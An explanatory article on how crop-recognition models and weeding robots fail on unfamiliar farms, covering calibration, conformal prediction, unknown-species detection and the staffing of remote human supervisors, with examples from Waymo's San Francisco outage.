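In one test, they trained detectors to find wheat heads in photographs taken near the ground, then ran them on drone images, which had a new viewpoint and less detail. With the largest model, wheat pretraining raised average precision from 34.2% to 35.4% on one set of drone images and from 27.4% to 28.3% on a coarser set. A medium-sized model gained more, 3.7 and 2.4 points. The coarser set came from Yangling in China, which had also supplied more of the pretraining images than any other site, so the backbone had already been pretrained on wheat from there, though not on aerial images of it.

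The wheat model improved more on other plants. In images of several crops, its largest version raised the average intersection over union from 78.4% to 90.7%, and in images of mixed crops and weeds from 64.5% to 70.0%. However, the added layers were trained on images from the same collections as the test images, so these results show that features learned from wheat are useful for other plants, but not how well the model would do on a new farm.

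Pretraining on a single crop can also be too narrow. In *A100*, Das, Afreen and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on about 3 million images of more than 100 crops, roughly half of them taken on Indian farms. They then trained several models to identify 32 crops from 9,136 labelled pictures. A100 got 98.0% right, compared with 95.2% for the same network pretrained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet and 83.9% for FoMo4Wheat, which was pretrained on wheat images.

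Das and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the pretraining images matters most. That is plausible, but FoMo4Wheat also has a different architecture, and the team retrained its whole backbone, which its developers intended to stay frozen. Comparing A100 with the same network pretrained on ImageNet is cleaner, and there farm images added 2.8 points. With the full set of about 914,000 labelled training images, both versions reached 99.9%. The team also split the images at random, so training and test images could come from the same fields.

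Outlining a crop seems to transfer more easily than naming a species, as it did in the BASF trials. *DepthCropSeg++* (2026) presents a foundation model for crop segmentation. Its intersection over union was 93.1% on the full test set, 90.1% on crop varieties it had not trained on and 86.9% at night.

### Models without a fixed list of species

More images and better features don't help with a species that has no label. The drone images from the BASF trials included proso millet, which wasn't on the network's list of species, and DINOv2's F1 for it was 0.

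Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words, have no fixed list of possible answers. In *Are vision-language models ready to zero-shot replace supervised classification models in agriculture?*, Ranario and Earles (2025) tested 11 of these models on 26 collections of farm images. On the four collections of crops and weeds, the best model, Google's Gemini-3 Pro, was right 74% of the time when it chose the species from a list and 32% of the time when it had to name the species without one. Always giving the most common answer in each collection would have scored 38%.

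Strict name matching makes the 32% somewhat too low. The figure rose to 39% when a second language model accepted synonyms, but a human reviewer agreed with only 63% of the disputed decisions checked for these species.

Ranario and Earles also trained a small conventional classifier on each collection, and it scored 99%. This comparison favours the small classifier because its training and test images came from the same collections. On an unfamiliar farm, its accuracy could fall sharply, as happened with Mohanty's PlantVillage network, and the gap between the two kinds of model could be much smaller.

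A few examples can also help. When Ranario and Earles put five labelled pictures into the prompt of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, its average accuracy without a list rose from 13% to 42%. The examples came from the same collections as the test pictures, so they resembled the test pictures more than a farmer's own reference photographs might.

These models also struggle with weeds in other tests. *Multi-label Instance-level Generalised Visual Grounding in Agriculture* (Haghighat, 2026) reports that on AgroBench, a set of questions written by agricultural experts, the best model identified 55% of weeds and open models did little better than guessing.

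The models may be able to distinguish more species than they can name. In *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report*, Ranario, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model. They trained a simple classifier on features from its image encoder, and it identified species with an F1 of 0.78, close to the 0.82 they got from DINOv3. But the full model named the right species only about 20% of the time. Ranario and colleagues suggest that the encoder captures the differences between plants, but the language part lacks the botanical knowledge to name them.

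As they acknowledge, the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the classifier had labelled examples and a fixed list to choose from. Its training and test pictures also came from the same collections, so it may have used background shortcuts, as in PlantVillage.

Ranario and colleagues then tried to get the missing names from the model by giving it more time to reason. It was right 19% of the time when it worked through a checklist of plant features, and 20% when it chose among several of its own answers. Giving it notes it had written about earlier successes and mistakes lowered its accuracy to 17%. Among the plant disease classes that the notes didn't cover, accuracy rose for 43 and fell for 45. The team conclude that reasoning can't supply knowledge the model never acquired, and propose letting it consult a botanical reference. They ran these tests only on Gemma, and a larger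 commercial model might already know more of the names.

The model in *WeedExpert-R1* avoids part of the problem because the user names the weed to look for. It located some species that were missing from its weed training data, such as Canada thistle. However, the paper shows only a handful of selected pictures and reports no success rate, and the underlying general model may well have learned about thistles during its original pretraining. A farmer also has to know which weed to ask for, which is unlikely when a species first arrives in the field.

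## Can a robot tell when it should not act?

Even the largest pretrained models lose accuracy on new farms, and a model with a fixed list of species misclassifies every plant that isn't on the list. A robot could limit the harm by abstaining, or declining to act when its confidence is too low. To do this, it needs a threshold based on how harmful its mistakes would be, and a confidence score that stays accurate in an unfamiliar field.

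### A rule based on costs

Suppose killing a crop plant costs 10, leaving a weed costs 1 and asking a person costs 0.3. If p is the probability that a plant is a weed, the expected costs are:

kill: 10 × (1 − p)

leave: p

ask: 0.3

Killing the plant has a lower expected loss than asking when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 0.3, or p is above 0.97. Leaving the plant has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below 0.3. The robot should ask when p is between 0.3 and 0.97.

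| p | Kill | Leave | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.0 | 0.20 | 0.3 | Leave |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.3 | Ask |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.3 | Kill |

A robot that cannot ask a person should kill the plant when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. At that threshold, killing the plant and leaving it both have an expected loss of 0.91. An answer can reduce the expected loss by at most 0.91, so asking is never worthwhile if it adds a larger loss. The rule also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

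The rule depends on p being accurate. Suppose that in a new field, only 80% of the plants that the model scores at 0.98 are weeds. Killing one then has an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, ten times what the robot calculated. The expected loss is only 0.8 for leaving the plant and 0.3 for asking, so the robot picks the worst of its three options. Over 1,000 such plants, it destroys 200 crop plants instead of 20.

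### Where confidence scores come from

Most classifiers use softmax scores. The network gives each class a raw score, and the softmax function raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total. With raw scores of 4 for weed and 0 for crop, weed gets a softmax score of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 55.6, or 0.98. Training pushes up the correct class's score on the training images, but nothing ensures that predictions scored 0.98 will be right 98% of the time in another field.

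An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The networks tend to give similar scores for familiar plants, because they all learned the same answers, but training doesn't ensure this for unfamiliar ones. If five networks give a plant weed scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.55 and 0.49, a robot using only the first network would kill the plant, but one using the average of 0.80 should ask a person first.

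*ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input, such as an image of a seedling too blurred for anyone to identify. In an ensemble, disagreement between the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty. If all the networks in an ensemble of five give a score of 0.6, aleatoric uncertainty is more likely.

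Running five networks takes about five times as much computation, which is a problem on a robot. Probabilistic networks, which treat their parameters as uncertain instead of fixed, need less computation. The usual shortcut is Monte Carlo dropout, which processes the same picture several times, switches off a random part of the network each time and averages the results. Farag and colleagues warn that this method tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

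Their own method adds a few small layers to a frozen backbone and saves several versions of those layers during one training run. Because all versions share the backbone, the method stores far fewer parameters than an ensemble of full networks. Its calibration under distribution shift was competitive with the ensemble's on images of cauliflower in open fields and sweet peppers in a glasshouse.

### What calibration error measures

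Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The model might label 600 of 1,000 plants with a confidence of 0.98 and get 80% of them right, and label the other 400 with a confidence of 0.70 and get 70% right. Its calibration error would be 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.108.

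This number weights overconfidence and underconfidence equally, but the two errors have different costs for a weeder. When plants that score 0.98 are weeds only 80% of the time, killing them costs 1.7 more per plant than asking. If plants that scored 0.80 were weeds 98% of the time, the gap between score and frequency would be just as large, but the robot would ask about plants it should have killed, which would cost only 0.1 more per plant.

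Abstaining also means doing less work in order to make fewer errors. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the two quantities that researchers track: the share of cases the model handles itself, and its accuracy on those cases. In the example above, the model is right about 76% of all 1,000 plants. If it handles only the 600 it is most confident about, its accuracy rises to just 80%. With accurate confidence scores, it would have been 98%. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) calls covariate shift a critical but underexplored challenge for this kind of selective prediction.

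### Confidence in an unfamiliar field

*WeedsGalore* compared an ordinary segmentation network with a probabilistic version that used Monte Carlo dropout and five passes per image. Both were trained on 2023 drone images of a maize field near Potsdam, Germany, then tested on 2024 images of another field with later growth stages and a different amount of plant cover.

| Test field and network | Crop, intersection over union | Weed, intersection over union | Calibration error |
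|---|---|---|---|
| Home field, ordinary | 67.9% | 72.1% | 0.0058 |
| Home field, probabilistic | 69.3% | 72.2% | 0.0041 |
| New field, ordinary | 35.7% | 54.8% | 0.129 |
| New field, probabilistic | 50.4% | 57.3% | 0.089 |

The home figures in the table are for colour images. With two extra bands beyond visible light, calibration error at home was even lower, at 0.0048 and 0.0018.

The probabilistic network's advantage on crops grew from about 1 point at home to 15 points in the new field, and its confidence was closer to its accuracy in both places. But both networks' calibration error was more than 20 times as high in the new field as at home. An error of 0.089 is too large for the cost rule. If that error applied evenly to plants scored at 0.98, about 89% of them would be weeds, and each kill would have an expected cost of 1.1. The evidence is also limited, because the scores come from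 six patches covering 90 m² of one field.

The probabilistic network missed many of the maize plants where weeds covered the ground completely. Its uncertainty there was very high, so *WeedsGalore* suggests that a weeding machine could choose not to spray. That would protect the maize but leave the weeds in the patches that most need weeding. The researchers based this suggestion on uncertainty maps and didn't test a rule for when not to spray. In the home field, uncertainty was also high along the edges of plants and on small lumps of soil, so a weeder would have to combine the uncertainty of many pixels into one score per plant.

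A larger shift produced much worse calibration. Another network, trained on hand-held photographs of maize fields, found essentially no maize in the same drone images. Its scores imply that it labelled at most about half the pixels correctly, and its calibration error of 0.52 suggests that it was almost certain about nearly every pixel.

Satellite mapping has the same problem on a larger scale. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests a released model that classifies land from three satellite images taken at different times in the season. Its developers had fine-tuned it on about 5,000 samples from the United States. In tests across 37 sites in 12 countries, the model's accuracy averaged 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe.

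The team then kept the location fixed and changed only the dates of the images. When the dates didn't match the local growing season, accuracy fell sharply but softmax confidence stayed high. Calibration error rose in seven of eight comparisons, and the model confidently mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each affected scene. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the classes, calculated using Monte Carlo dropout, reflected the change in all eight comparisons.

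That is more encouraging than the warning from Farag and colleagues, but the two findings are compatible. A model's uncertainty can rise enough to show that something is wrong with a whole scene but still be too low to set a threshold for each plant. In this case, the operator could also have found the problem by checking the image dates against the local growing season before running the model.

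A confidence threshold also keeps the robot from discovering its confident mistakes in a new field, because it never asks about plants it is sure of. One remedy is to ask about a sample of those plants. With the costs above, asking about the first 50 plants scored at 0.98 costs 15. If the score is accurate, about one of them is a crop plant and killing all 50 would have cost 10, so the check wastes 5. If only 80% are weeds, about ten are crop plants and killing all 50 would have cost 100, so the check saves 85.

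### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate. In *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025) tried it on a classifier for spraying. The team, from the University of Bordeaux and the company EXXACT Robotics, had 510,600 images from 21 European farms. Each image represents the patch of ground under one nozzle and has one of six labels: weed, background or one of four crops.

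With a target of 90%, the basic method works like this:

1. Set aside labelled images that the network did not train on. These are the calibration images.
2. For each one, calculate how strange the true label looked to the network. The simplest measure is 1 minus the softmax score of the true label.
3. Find the value that 90% of these strangeness scores don't exceed.
4. For a new image, calculate the strangeness of every possible label, and put each label that doesn't exceed this value into the set.

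Suppose the value is 0.75. Then the set includes every label with a softmax score of at least 0.25. An image with scores of 0.55 for weed, 0.40 for beet and 0.05 for background gets the set "weed or beet". An image with a score of 0.93 for weed gets only "weed".

The guarantee follows from ranking the true labels of all the images by strangeness. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its true label is equally likely to land at any rank, so it has about a 10% chance of falling in the strangest tenth. Exact versions make a small correction for the number of calibration images. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, which produces larger sets. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification*, Melki, Diallo and colleagues (2023) used a network that was right only 68% of the time. Their sets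 contained the true label 89.6% of the time, but they averaged 2.6 of the six possible labels, which makes it hard to decide whether to open a nozzle.

The guarantee also holds only on average. In the 2023 study, the calibration and test images came from the same collection, yet coverage (the share of sets that contain the true label) ranged from 87.2% at one location under a sunny sky to 99.0% at another under cloud. To address this, the team calibrated each combination of location and sky separately, but that requires labelled images from every combination, and a new farm has none.

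In 2025, Melki and colleagues calibrated the weed class separately, so that the 90% target applied to weeds. They compared three rules for turning a set into a decision, first on images from the same farms as the training data:

| Rule | Share of weeds sprayed | Share of spraying that hit weeds |
|---|---|---|
| Spray if the set includes "weed" | 90% | 63% |
| Spray if "weed" ranks first in the set | 76% | 75% |
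| Spray if "weed" is the only label | 70% | 83% |

Only the first rule has the guarantee. Under that rule, the robot sprays when in doubt, which makes sense if the herbicide spares the crop and missed weeds are the main worry. A hoe that follows the cost rule should ask when the result is "weed or beet".

### What breaks on a new farm

The rank argument fails if the new images come from a different source than the calibration images. The strangeness threshold stays where it was, but the true labels may now look stranger to the network. Melki and colleagues tested this on images from ten new farms without retraining or recalibrating. Seven reached 90% coverage of weeds and three didn't. These four show the range:

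| Farm | Weeds covered | Average labels per set | Sets with one label | Images with weeds | Images sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 1.38 | 67% | 24% | 69% |
| 7 | 90% | 1.11 | 90% | 22% | 46% |
| 20 | 78% | 1.35 | 71% | 17% | 39% |
| 23 | 85% | 1.39 | 66% | 27% | 43% |

On Farm 20, the sprayer would miss 22% of the weeds, more than twice the promised rate. Average coverage over the ten farms was still 90%. The paper describes coverage across all deployment farms as guaranteed, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it for farms that differ from the calibration data. The average is encouraging, but it describes only these ten farms and doesn't reduce the number of weeds missed on Farm 20.

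The sets also give little warning that the model is performing poorly. Melki and colleagues suggest that lower coverage, larger sets and fewer sets with one label can be signs of this. But nobody can measure coverage without labels, and the other two signs were nearly the same on Farm 5, where coverage was 94%, as on Farm 20. On Farm 5, the network met its coverage guarantee by spraying almost three times as much ground as had weeds on it.

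Recalibrating on the new farm would restore the guarantee there without retraining the network. With 100 labelled weeds, coverage would typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%. But someone has to label those weeds, and the guarantee lapses again when the field changes enough. The team didn't run a field trial, and their calculations assume that the camera sees each plant once and that the wind never carries spray sideways.

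### Species the model has never learned

Conformal prediction offers no protection against unknown species, because its prediction sets can't include a species that isn't on the classifier's list of labels. Softmax has the same limitation because it divides all the probability among the known classes.

A network can even be more confident about a new kind of plant than about the plants it was trained on. Suppose it distinguishes weeds from beets mainly by their narrow leaves, and a typical weed gets a raw score 4 higher for "weed" than for "beet". A new plant with even narrower leaves might get a score 8 higher, which raises the softmax score for "weed" from 0.98 to 0.9997. This could happen with the barley that growers around Valthermond sow among their beets, and the robot would then kill the barley without asking the grower.

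Researchers have worked on this question for at least a decade. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (2025) describes a contest in which systems trained on 1,000 species had to attach a confidence score to each answer. Many test images showed species outside the training set, and some didn't show plants at all.

The best-documented system of this kind in agriculture is *InsectNet* (Chiranjeevi, Saadati and colleagues, 2024), a classifier trained on iNaturalist photographs that recognises 2,526 insect species with 96.4% accuracy. The app first checks whether a photograph looks unfamiliar. If so, it shows a warning with its best guess, which the user can still act on. Otherwise, it can give a conformal set of possible species, such as two closely related ones that it can't tell apart.

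The check uses an energy score, which depends on the size of the raw scores. Raw scores of 4 and 0 give the same softmax result as 14 and 10, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but their energy scores differ widely. Low raw scores for every class suggest that the picture resembles nothing in the training data. *Deep learning powered real-time identification of insects using citizen science data* (Chiranjeevi, Sadaati and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that the energy score separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with 90% accuracy.

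Some of the unfamiliar pictures were easy to reject because they showed other living things or inanimate objects. The 2023 version also reports that the model often gives confident but wrong answers for pests that resemble a known species but aren't in the training data. Its examples are the northern and western corn rootworms.

*Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder these look-alikes are to detect. It tested 38 methods on classifiers for moths from three regions. The table shows results for a classifier trained on 2,497 species from northeastern North America. Each figure is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen unknown species as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing would score 50%.

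| Unknown species | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Moths from the same region | 86.7% | 72.8% |
| Moths from Australia | 93.6% | 78.2% |
| Other insects and arachnids | 94.3% | 91.0% |

Unknown moths from the same region were the hardest to detect, probably because more of them belong to the same genus as a known species. If the pattern holds for plants, a robot would detect an invader from another continent more easily than a local weed that its developers left out of the training data. None of the newer methods that work on an already trained classifier clearly beat softmax confidence on unknown moths. The energy score did nearly as well as softmax on animals that weren't moths but much worse on unknown moths, which fits InsectNet's trouble with rootworms.

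Showing the network some unlisted species during training can help it detect others. For Central America, where the training set was small, Chen and colleagues added pictures of 4,000 other moth species and trained the network to treat them as unfamiliar. The energy score's result for unknown local moths rose from 85.3% to about 90%. When they used pictures of everyday objects instead, it stayed at 85.3%. A company that sells a weeder could do the same with pictures of other plants from the region, even if it never plans to have the weeder identify them.

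False alarms limit how useful any such detector is. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of known plants and 90% of unknown ones, and that 100 of the 10,000 plants in a field belong to unknown species. It flags 90 unknown plants and 990 known ones, so 11 out of 12 flags are false. If each question costs 0.3, asking about all 1,080 flagged plants costs 324, or 3.6 for each unknown plant found.

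Some machines can avoid the problem. A weeder that removes everything except the crop doesn't need to identify a new weed, provided the weed doesn't look like the crop. Falling back to a broader group, as in the BASF trials, could also help when a new species belongs to a group the model can recognize. *Towards Unsupervised Weed Scouting for Agricultural Robotics* (Hall, Dayoub and colleagues, 2017) describes software that groups plants by appearance without naming them. It separated cotton from grasses with no prior training on either. Someone still has to say which group is the crop, but doesn't have to label each plant.

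### The cost of doing nothing

Skipping a weed usually does little harm, because the robot may remove it on the next pass. But a model with low confidence on one species will probably skip it every time, and those plants grow, compete with the crop and set seed. A skipped volunteer potato in a Dutch beet field may also put the farmer in breach of the rules on blight. The harm from leaving a plant therefore depends on the species and how late in the season it is, and the robot's thresholds for acting should change with it.

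A sprayer whose herbicide spares the crop has a different safe default. When its camera or model becomes unreliable, it can spray the whole strip, as a conventional sprayer would. The farmer then loses the herbicide savings but not the crop. Even on Farm 5, where the conformal sprayer wasted the most herbicide, it would have sprayed 31% less ground than a conventional machine.

Scouting robots can record a plant or insect as "unknown" and keep the picture. The delay in identifying it does little harm unless it is spreading, and even then a wrong name can be worse. Chiranjeevi and colleagues recommend that experts confirm InsectNet's identifications before anyone relies on them to keep invasive species out.

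A robot driving between rows can't simply skip a decision, because it is already moving. It can ignore one bad picture and rely on its inertial sensor until the next, but the clearance is too narrow for it to do this for long. LeCropFollow showed one way to keep driving under uncertainty, which is to pass the full spread of its heatmaps to the planner. Stopping avoids a collision, but a stopped robot blocks the lane and does no work, and someone may have to walk into the maize to restart it.

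The cost rule applies here too, with different numbers. If a stop costs 5 and hitting the row costs 50, the robot should stop only when the chance of a collision is above 10%. At that cost, it should never stop to identify a single plant, because the answer is worth at most 0.91. If a weeder can ask only by stopping, it should keep moving, kill the plants it scores above 0.91 and leave the rest.

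## What happens when the robot hands the problem to a person?

The cost rule for asking a person used the same cost for every question and treated every answer as correct. In practice, the cost depends on who answers, how many other machines that person looks after, and how long the robot stands still while it waits.

In research trials, a worker often follows the robot through the field and corrects it by hand. Some commercial tractors send an alert to the farmer's phone, and some manufacturers run remote centres whose staff watch machines on many farms.

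### The Carnegie Mellon tractor

*A System for Semi-Autonomous Tractor Operations* (Stentz, Dima and colleagues, 2002) describes a system in which one person supervises several tractors. The person first drives the routes, and the software divides them among the fleet. Each tractor looks for people, animals and other vehicles in its path. When it detects one, it stops until the supervisor sends advice over a wireless link. It also monitors its own operation to detect when it needs help.

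The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Orchard Spraying* reports that the team's first version, built on a single tractor, drove 7 km through a Florida orange grove while spraying water and needed no human intervention. That was a good result for the driving software, but the run hardly tested the fallback of handing problems to a person. The tractor was also repeating a path that a person had already driven.

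*Development and Implementation of a Team of Robotic Tractors* (Johnson, Naffin and colleagues, 2009) describes a later Carnegie Mellon project in which one team leader remotely commanded and monitored three tractors as they harvested peat. The tractors completed more than 100 test missions in a working bog in one season.

### Who answers today

Deere hands the problem to the farmer. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers*, Deere manager Michael Porter says the farmer maps the field, sets up the tillage tool and leaves. The tractor uses sixteen cameras to check for obstacles. The farmer can watch the camera feeds on a phone and, if something blocks the way, tell the tractor to go around it.

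Porter also said a farmer could start the tractor in spring, sleep through the night and wake up to a field ready for planting. This sales claim holds only if nothing stops the tractor. If a fallen branch stops it at 1 a.m. and the farmer wakes at 6, the tractor loses five hours of work. Deere was offering the system only for corn and soybean fields in the Midwest, which probably makes such surprises rarer.

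Sabanto, which fits autonomy kits to existing tractors, has hired remote staff. Fleet Maintenance's *Autonomous tractors usher in new operators, technicians* (2024) describes the job from a single advertisement. The employees talk to farm managers every day, assign work to the tractors through an app and monitor it. If a tractor's wheels get stuck in wet ground, the tractor pauses and the employee can mark the spot as one to avoid. Someone may still have to go and pull the tractor out. Sabanto also advertises live video from the tractors.

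Carbon Robotics, which makes a laser weeder, runs a remote centre for tractors fitted with its autonomy kit. The centre's staff deal with obstructions that stop a tractor, such as a coyote or an irrigation pipe, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*. Farmers can follow progress on a satellite map but don't have to handle the stops. The centre receives camera, radar and positioning data over Starlink satellites (Via Satellite, 2025).

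In its launch announcement, carried by Precision Farming Dealer, Carbon Robotics promises continuous monitoring, immediate intervention and fewer stoppages, but gives no intervention rate or response time. Its 2026 job advertisement for a *Sr. Manager, Autonomous Support Operations* lists both among the figures the manager would track, along with the number of machines per operator, and a farmer comparing tractors would want all three.

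Operators of driverless road vehicles are no more open. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often remote workers help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Published counts can also mislead. An earlier letter from Markey's office cites a former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day, while Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for 2020. The two figures may count different kinds of event, but according to the letter, the reason for the gap is unclear.

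### How many robots can one person look after?

Research robots provide better numbers. The robots that sowed cover crops under maize averaged 767 m between interventions. At 0.9 m/s, that is one every 14.2 minutes. Suppose each case takes 3 minutes of a person's time and the robot stands still meanwhile. Each robot then needs 3 minutes of help in every 17.2, so the number that would keep one person fully busy is:

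(14.2 + 3) / 3 = 5.7 robots

But a person who is always busy can't respond immediately, and sometimes two robots stop at once. The table shows what happens if the times between failures and the times needed to fix them vary randomly around these averages. It uses the standard queueing formula for one repairer and a fixed number of machines.

| Robots per person | Time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots driving, on average |
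|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 1.2 min | 2.3 |
| 5 | 74% | 3.2 min | 3.5 |
| 6 | 83% | 4.5 min | 3.9 |
| 10 | 99% | 13 min | 4.7 |

One person can keep at most 4.7 robots (14.2/3) driving, however many the farm buys. Going from five robots to ten adds only slightly more than one working robot.

In the late-season Brazilian maize, the systems did far worse. The robot running *LeCropFollow* hit something about every 15 m, or every 16 seconds. If each collision took 3 minutes to sort out, the robot would drive only 8% of the time and need a full-time helper. A worker standing next to it might straighten it in 20 seconds. The robot would then drive about 45% of the time, but the worker still couldn't look after a second one.

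The two rates come from different machines, and only the Brazilian one counts every collision. But even a rate between the two would change how many people are needed. Sivakumar and colleagues measured one collision per 146 m for CropFollow++. At that rate, fewer than two robots would keep a person fully busy if every collision needed help.

Labour savings therefore depend on reliability. Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2023), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, modelled how much supervision would maximise a farm's profit if no law required any. The optimum ranged from 13% to 85% of the machines' time in the field, depending on the number of interventions, the number of robots and where the supervisor was. *Optimal use of agricultural robot in arable crop rotation*, a Dutch study of a 200-hectare farm, also found that remote supervision time was important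 in determining how much a robot is worth using. Both results come from models of farm economics, so their accuracy depends on the intervention rates used as inputs.

### When many machines need help at once

The table assumes that robots fail independently. A big remote centre does very well under that assumption. If twenty people share 100 robots, someone is usually free, and the average wait is well under a minute. One person with five robots has the same workload, but each robot waits about three minutes.

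Distribution shift breaks the assumption because it affects many robots at once. Maize on neighbouring farms reaches the same growth stage in the same few weeks, and one storm can flatten stalks across a county. Suppose denser leaves cut the distance between interventions from 767 m to 146 m for all 100 robots. Each person can then keep only 0.9 robots driving, so the twenty people keep 18 driving, down from about 80. The other 82 are getting help or waiting for it.

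Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. Waymo eventually paused the service and had the cars pull over.

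More detail emerged at a city hearing in March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reported 1,593 stoppages among the roughly 800 Waymo cars that entered the affected area, so some cars stopped more than once. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The head of the department said city crews had to move many of the cars, but Waymo counted only two that first responders moved by hand, along with 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks.

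In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is plenty if cars rarely need help. But if 800 cars in San Francisco each sent a request at the same moment, and each request took 30 seconds to answer, the last car would wait more than five minutes even if all 70 assistants were helping that city.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, and its software could handle them. The shift was in how often the cars met them. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably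 have missed the problem, because someone would have answered the single request quickly.

A field robot that stops usually blocks nobody, so a backlog on farms would be less dangerous. It could still be expensive, since weeds keep growing and the weather may allow only a few days for the work. Carbon Robotics' advertisement lists seasonal staffing, backup arrangements and cover across several time zones as requirements. Staff in other time zones help with night shifts, but a daytime surge still requires spare people who know what to do.

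### Lost connections and slow help

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Waymo blames the backlog for the delays, and it is unclear how much lost connections added to them. But the event shows how one failure can increase the need for help while cutting vehicles off from the people who provide it.

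Several of the road-vehicle companies told Markey's office that their vehicles move to a safe state, typically by pulling over, when they can't reach remote staff in time. This is easier for a tractor, which can usually stop where it is. Carbon Robotics also uses a satellite link, so it doesn't depend on rural mobile coverage. But a remote stop button doesn't work without a connection, so the tractor still needs to detect obstacles by itself, using its cameras, radar and bumper bars.

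Even a working link adds a delay. Companies that gave Markey's office their averages reported one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's averaged 150 milliseconds to its staff in the United States and 250 to those in the Philippines. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay hardly matters for a tractor that has already stopped and is waiting for a yes or no.

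A person takes much longer to respond than the link takes to carry the signal. A maize robot that points 5° off course reaches the row in about two seconds. In that time, someone watching six video feeds would have to look at the right one, understand the problem and act. Remote staff can therefore seldom prevent such a collision, but they can help afterwards if the robot can drive itself free.

### Inattention and wrong answers

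Reliable machines create a different problem, because their supervisors have little to do for long periods. Some failures also produce no alert, so the supervisors have to notice them.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, an experiment on the remote monitoring of automated road vehicles, some vehicles asked for assistance, but others stayed put after a light turned green, sat blocked at a junction or stopped without giving a reason. Each vehicle produced about one such event every ten minutes, not far from the cover-crop robots' rate of one every 14, and the events lasted 51 seconds on average. A visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions. Supervisors can therefore also err by stepping in when a machine would have managed alone, and on a busy day that takes time away from another machine that needs help.

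A person who does pay attention may still give the wrong answer. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport safety agency, describes a case from Austin, Texas. On January 12, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

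The car had already done the right thing, so asking the assistant made the outcome worse. The assistant was in Michigan, so the long-distance link to the Philippines is an unlikely cause. The agency hasn't yet determined the probable cause. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites this case as a reason to doubt that.

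If the right answer is "yes" 99 times in a row, a person may stop looking properly before the hundredth, though the Austin case doesn't show that the assistant was answering out of habit. False alarms have the same effect. With the earlier detector for unknown species, 11 out of 12 flags were false, so anyone checking them would soon expect the next one to be false too.

Approval by habit also undermines the cost rule. For a plant that is a weed with probability 0.9, asking cost 0.3, leaving it 0.9 and killing it 1.0. Now suppose the person approves every request to kill. Asking then costs:

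0.3 + 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.3

That makes asking a person the worst of the three options, because it takes staff time and the robot kills just as many crop plants. A company could check for this by mixing in pictures with known answers and measuring how often its staff get them right.

### Reducing the need for help

The simplest protection is to make sure the machine can stop safely and wait. Stopping works better in a field than at a junction, where Waymo's stalled cars sometimes got in the way of emergency vehicles. It doesn't protect against confident mistakes, though, because they never trigger a request for help.

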